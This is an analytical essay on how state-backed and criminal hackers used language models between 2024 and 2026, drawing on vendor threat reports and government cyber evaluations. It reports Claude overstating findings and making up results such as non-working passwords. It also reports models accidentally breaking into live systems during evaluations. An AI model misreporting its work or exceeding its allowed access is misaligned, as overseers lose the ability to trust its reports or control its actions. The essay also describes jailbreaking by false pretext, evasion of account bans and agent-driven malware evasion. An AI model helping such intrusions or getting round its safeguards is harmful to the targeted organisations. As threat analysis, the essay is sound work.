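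Amit Yoran, then chief executive of the security firm Tenable, told the Associated Press that "of course" bad actors were using LLMs, and that "that decision was made when Pandora's Box was opened". Bajak also reported that critics thought OpenAI had released ChatGPT too hastily in November 2022, with security largely an afterthought. If the critics are right, OpenAI and Microsoft were responding to a problem their own choice had helped create, and they deserve less credit for closing the accounts, though they would still have been right to close them and to disclose them.

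Microsoft's commercial motive could also distort the findings in either direction, because public alarm about hackers using AI helps it sell security products, while reassurance helps it sell AI. The main finding in February 2024, that the models gave hackers little help, suits the AI business better, so it would be a mistake to look only for exaggeration.

OpenAI's June 2026 report raises a similar difficulty. One of the two campaigns it describes, probably from China, spread claims that data centres were raising Americans' electricity bills. OpenAI depends on data centres, and it chooses which campaigns to expose. By publicising this one, it could make an argument that hurts its business look like foreign propaganda. To its credit, OpenAI wrote that the campaign exploited existing public concerns, and that it had found no evidence of the campaign spreading meaningfully beyond its own activity.

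The companies had a reasonable case for publishing. Microsoft wanted other defenders to know about "early-stage, incremental moves" by well-known groups and how it was countering them. OpenAI argued that openness makes everyone better prepared, and its February 2025 report has a good example. While investigating accounts potentially linked to North Korea, OpenAI found previously unknown web addresses connected with the group's programs. It submitted them to an online scanning service, and several security vendors can now detect the programs. The February 2024 posts contained almost nothing that other companies could act on so directly, so they were more useful as a warning than for catching anyone.

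### What closing an account achieves

A threat actor who loses an account has to open another, and also needs new infrastructure if the old servers helped identify it. This takes time and may lead the group to use a weaker model. The investigation that leads to a closure can also produce evidence for other companies, as the North Korean case did.

But new accounts are easy to get. A Vietnamese operation called Storm-1152, which sold fraudulent Microsoft accounts to other criminals, had created about 750 million of them before Microsoft acted against it in 2023. Users can also evade country bans. OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, but the Russian operators in its October 2026 report used VPNs, which hide where a user is connecting from.

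A group can also move to another provider. In February 2025 OpenAI described accounts, probably Chinese, whose operators had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The tool appeared to run on an open-weight model from Meta, so OpenAI could stop helping with the code but could not shut down the tool. Criminals do the same outside AI. Microsoft's *Disrupting Fox Tempest* (2026) describes a service that made malicious software look legitimate by abusing the digital signatures used to verify a program's origin. After Microsoft disrupted the service, the group behind it tried to move its operations and customers to another signing service. Watts listed indifference to account shutdowns among the common characteristics of APMs, one of the groups that Microsoft proposed to disrupt by disabling accounts.

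Microsoft had already taken more severe action against Emerald Sleet. In December 2019 it obtained a court order to seize 50 of the group's internet domains, and a continuing arrangement lets it act quickly against new ones. Microsoft says this significantly hinders the group. That may be true, but in February 2024 it described Emerald Sleet as having been "highly active throughout 2023".

Closing an account also stops the company from seeing what the user is doing. But leaving it open could mean knowingly serving a North Korean intelligence operation, which would be hard to defend for longer than an investigation needs. OpenAI admitted that it could not stop all misuse and set the more modest aim of making it "harder for malicious actors to remain undetected". Judging whether the February 2024 closures did that would require knowing how many of the five groups came back and how long it took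 to find them. Neither company included these figures in its announcement.

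## Does the finding of limited benefit to hackers still hold?

OpenAI's phrase "limited, incremental" means that its models gave hackers no new abilities and only a little help with existing ones. OpenAI's later cases supported the claim about new abilities for some time. *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 20 operations and deceptive networks that year by October. They included hackers linked to China and Iran, and OpenAI saw no evidence that its models had led them to breakthroughs in making malware. In October 2025, OpenAI was still describing threat actors who added AI to familiar methods to work faster.

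Working faster can be a large benefit, so those cases did not settle the second claim. Most of the newer evidence on hacking comes from other companies.

Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft*, published in March 2026, describes how hackers use AI through the stages of an attack, from researching targets to sorting stolen data. Most of them use it to produce text, code or media. Microsoft calls AI a "force multiplier" for this work, but people still control the objectives, the targets and the decision to deploy malware. Once hackers are inside a network, they mainly use AI as a research assistant to speed up what they already do.

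Most of the examples involve two North Korean groups. One, which Microsoft calls Jasper Sleet, consists of IT workers who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. They used AI to invent names suited to a claimed nationality, pick out the skills listed in job adverts, and put their own faces into stolen identity documents. Some disguised their accents with voice-changing software in interviews. Once hired, they used AI to write to colleagues and answer technical questions. Each task is small, and many honest employees use AI in the same way. Together, these uses may let someone hold a job he could not otherwise have got, which would be a large benefit to him and to North Korea. Microsoft does not report how often applicants succeeded with or without AI.

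Coral Sleet's activity is closer to conventional hacking. Microsoft reports that the group used AI coding tools to write and rewrite malware, and got around a model's safeguards to produce malicious code. It also used agentic tools, which carry out a series of steps with little human direction, to build fake company websites, set up servers and test malware. This is a real change from February 2024, when Microsoft matched none of the five groups to payload crafting or tool development. Part of the evidence is stylistic, such as emojis and conversational comments in the code. These suggest that AI wrote some of it, but a skilled programmer who used AI only to tidy a finished program might leave similar traces.

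Microsoft described agentic use in general as early experimentation. It had not seen threat actors use it on a large scale, and thought unreliability and operational risk were holding them back.

The report also reuses an example from February 2024, Emerald Sleet's research on the Follina vulnerability, without dating it, so a reader could easily take it for a recent case. Microsoft now adds that models help hackers understand such flaws more efficiently than manual research, but it gives no measurement to support this.

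### Intrusions carried out largely by AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has since described a more advanced use of language models by hackers. In mid-September 2025 it detected an espionage campaign by a group that it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions.

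The hackers had told Claude that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, including finding vulnerabilities, exploiting them and sorting stolen data. The hackers picked the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, and decided which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and its operator for two to ten minutes.

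Anthropic based the estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which at their peak arrived several times a second. No one types that fast, so this is good evidence that the work was automated. The evidence for the percentage is weaker, because Anthropic did not explain how it calculated the figure. The percentage also measures effort rather than importance, and a two-minute decision to attack a government agency may matter more than hours of scanning.

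Claude often overstated what it had found and sometimes made up results, such as passwords that did not work, so its operators had to check its claims. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools. Its main gain from using Claude was in labour, since a few people could run several intrusions at once. A handful of about 30 attempts succeeded, but it is hard to judge that rate without a figure for human teams attacking similar targets.

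Outsiders had reason to be cautious about Anthropic's report. AI CERTs, a company that offers AI certifications, noted that some researchers were concerned about the limited independent validation. Anthropic named no victims and published no technical traces that other defenders could look for in their own networks. It also benefits commercially if people believe its product can do the work of a team of experts, and it used the report to urge security teams to try AI for defence. But the report is embarrassing for Anthropic, whose safeguards failed, and the company chose to disclose the model's fabricated results.

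Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) gives outsiders more to check. Its main espionage case concerns a Russian group that Anthropic links, through public reporting, to Midnight Blizzard, which was not one of the five groups in the February 2024 report. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. It took mail records from at least eight organisations, software for a drone's vision system, and more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government authority. When security products detected the group's malware, AI agents modified it until it evaded them. The human operator stepped in mainly to refine the workflows.

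Anthropic named the malware this time, and Microsoft had reported on one of the group's methods of theft in July. These details support Anthropic's account of the intrusions, but not necessarily its account of how much of the work AI did.

The same report describes criminals working in a similar way. A suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment, used AI agents to do nearly all the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers.

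### Rare cases or a general change?

Anthropic's 2025 case and Microsoft's March 2026 report can both be accurate. Both companies report that people choose the targets. When Microsoft wrote that it had not seen agentic AI used at scale, it seems to have meant that few threat actors were using it, whereas Anthropic was describing the scale of one campaign. Anthropic can read what a hacker asks Claude to do, while Microsoft often sees only the effects on a victim's network, so an intrusion that Claude runs with common tools might look to Microsoft like the work of a quick and tireless person.

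Google's findings fit this pattern of a few advanced cases among many ordinary ones. Google (2025) reported in November that hackers were no longer using AI only to be more productive, and were experimenting with malware that calls a model while it runs. But the uses by state-backed groups in its next report, as listed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Nation-State Hackers Embrace Gemini AI for Malicious Campaigns, Google Finds*, are similar to those in Microsoft's 2024 post. They include scripting, gathering information on targets and researching publicly known vulnerabilities.

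By May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group had reported the first case in which it believes a threat actor used AI to develop a zero-day exploit, which targets a flaw unknown to the software's maker (*GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, 2026). Criminals had planned to use it against many victims, and Google thinks it may have stopped them in time. Google has "high confidence" that AI was involved, based on the structure and content of the code, which included an invented severity score, but it does not think they used its own model, Gemini. The exploit was less powerful than "AI-built zero-day" may suggest, because it bypassed only the second step of a login and the attacker still needed a valid password.

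State-backed groups were also using AI more heavily. The North Korean group APT45 sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google Threat Intelligence Group judged that the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI. If so, the benefit to APT45 was more than incremental, even though each prompt was routine. A suspected Chinese group also used agentic tools against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian cybersecurity platform. Still, Google found that hackers, like other users, most often used LLMs for research and troubleshooting.

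None of these companies has measured how common automated intrusions are. The closest to a count is Anthropic's analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that 67.3 per cent of them had used AI for offensive tools such as malware. This differs greatly from the translation and debugging reported in 2024, but the two groups are not comparable, because a hacker who only translates documents is less likely to be caught and banned.

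Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that the way of working it had documented in 2025 had spread to every class of threat actor it investigated, from state services to individuals. It also wrote that its published cases were not typical misuse, which is a good reason not to generalise from this finding. Government agencies provided better evidence of a general change that autumn, because they hear from victims whichever model the attacker used.

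In September, attacks had not risen to match the record rate at which software makers were fixing flaws (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). Early in November, experts had still not seen a corresponding rise in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were reporting incidents involving agentic tools. These statements may be compatible, since attackers could use AI in more of their attacks without exploiting more flaws overall.

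*UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) also reported that the FBI had warned that criminals and state-sponsored groups were using Artex, one of these tools. It was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission in October. The NCSC added that none of the weaknesses attackers were exploiting were new. AI agents helped attackers by searching exhaustively, learning quickly from failure and costing little to run, though for now they were also easy to detect.

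### The five groups since 2024

Among the five groups in the original report, Forest Blizzard provides the clearest later case. In July 2025 CERT-UA, Ukraine's government team for responding to cyberattacks, described malware called LAMEHUG that targeted Ukrainian government bodies. CERT-UA attributed it with moderate confidence to APT28, another name for Forest Blizzard. The malware sent requests to Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and ran the commands it returned to collect information and documents from the victim's computer.

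The case is weak evidence that language models benefit hackers. A competent programmer could have written those commands in advance, and a program that must contact an AI service during an attack gives defenders something to notice. Forest Blizzard may have been experimenting, or may have hoped that commands that varied between victims would be harder to recognise.

The case matters more for the remedy that Microsoft and OpenAI chose in 2024, which was to close the hackers' accounts. OpenAI had no account to close here, because the malware used Qwen through Hugging Face, a company that hosts models. Hugging Face could have cut off the malware's access, but Qwen is open-weight, so the group could also have run it on its own server, where no company could block it. Emerald Sleet may already work this way, since Genians found signs of local LLMs. Much less is on record about the other three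 groups.

Hackers can also use the closed models without opening accounts in their own names. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes services that register accounts automatically and switch between them, and the NCSC mentions illegal resellers of access. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, Anthropic found that the attacker had stolen a victim's key to an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other organisations. Requests made with a stolen key appear to the provider to come from a paying customer. The February 2024 method started from servers that Microsoft already knew about, so it might still have caught this, but only if the thief used one of those servers.

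The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that open-weight models had narrowed the gap with closed ones on cyber tasks. Two recent open-weight models from China, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months, and a few years ago the usual view would have been that open-weight models were too weak to matter much. AISI warned that the result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps that closed models made in spring 2026. If the lag stayed at four to seven months, an open-weight model comparable to the strongest closed model of November 2026 would arrive between March and June 2027.

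### What current models can do

Tests of what a model could do for hackers show a much larger change since GPT-4 than observed misuse does. Observed misuse includes only what hackers have been caught doing.

AISI measures this with cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model tries to break into by itself. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step range representing a small, weakly defended company network. AISI reported that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI then spent five months on a harder range called Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in.

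Two OpenAI models have now beaten it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both succeeded in every completed run, without human help. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
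|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its ranges before. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

The test was easier than a real attack in three ways. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no defenders were trying to stop the models, and a setup error gave them more access at the start than AISI had intended. The missing defenders may matter most, because the NCSC found AI agents to be noisy. A model that takes 15 hours and sets off alarms in the first hour might fail against a well-staffed bank but still succeed against a local council with nobody on duty at night.

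A hacker with an ordinary account would face the safeguards, which have improved. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around them, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests for forbidden cyber help, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The safeguards are a substantial obstacle, but a patient state-backed group can try many times. Switching them off is still the right way to measure capability. It also makes the comparison with 2024 fairer, because OpenAI's red teamers had worked with a version of GPT-4 that had few safety measures.

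Other evidence supports a large rise in capability, with limits. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, gave models tasks on real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on hard tasks rose from 17 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent with GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any task in the top category, "Elite". Martin also reported that, over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta accidentally broke into live systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords or keys.

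AISI said its results support OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cyber capability. A model can qualify for that rating if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

### Which parts applied only to GPT-4-era models?

OpenAI's comparison of GPT-4 with non-AI tools is out of date. The Astra models can build exploits and move through a network, tasks where GPT-4 added little. This probably costs less than a professional tester would charge for a day.

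Microsoft's statement that it had seen no significant attacks using LLMs is also out of date. AI-run intrusions into government agencies are significant by any sensible definition, and if Anthropic's account is right, they had happened by September 2025, with models far weaker than those of late 2026.

The report's description of ordinary use has held up much better. Google and Microsoft both found in 2026 that most hackers still use LLMs to research, translate, write and fix code. Hackers also still mostly lack new techniques, although using AI agents to rebuild malware whenever it is detected comes close to being one.

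But the lack of new techniques is less reassuring than it was in 2024. Many organisations have been safe largely because no skilled person had time to look for their mistakes. The NCSC now warns that AI can find in minutes a forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years. Its statement *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), issued the day AISI published its results, says that progress in AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".
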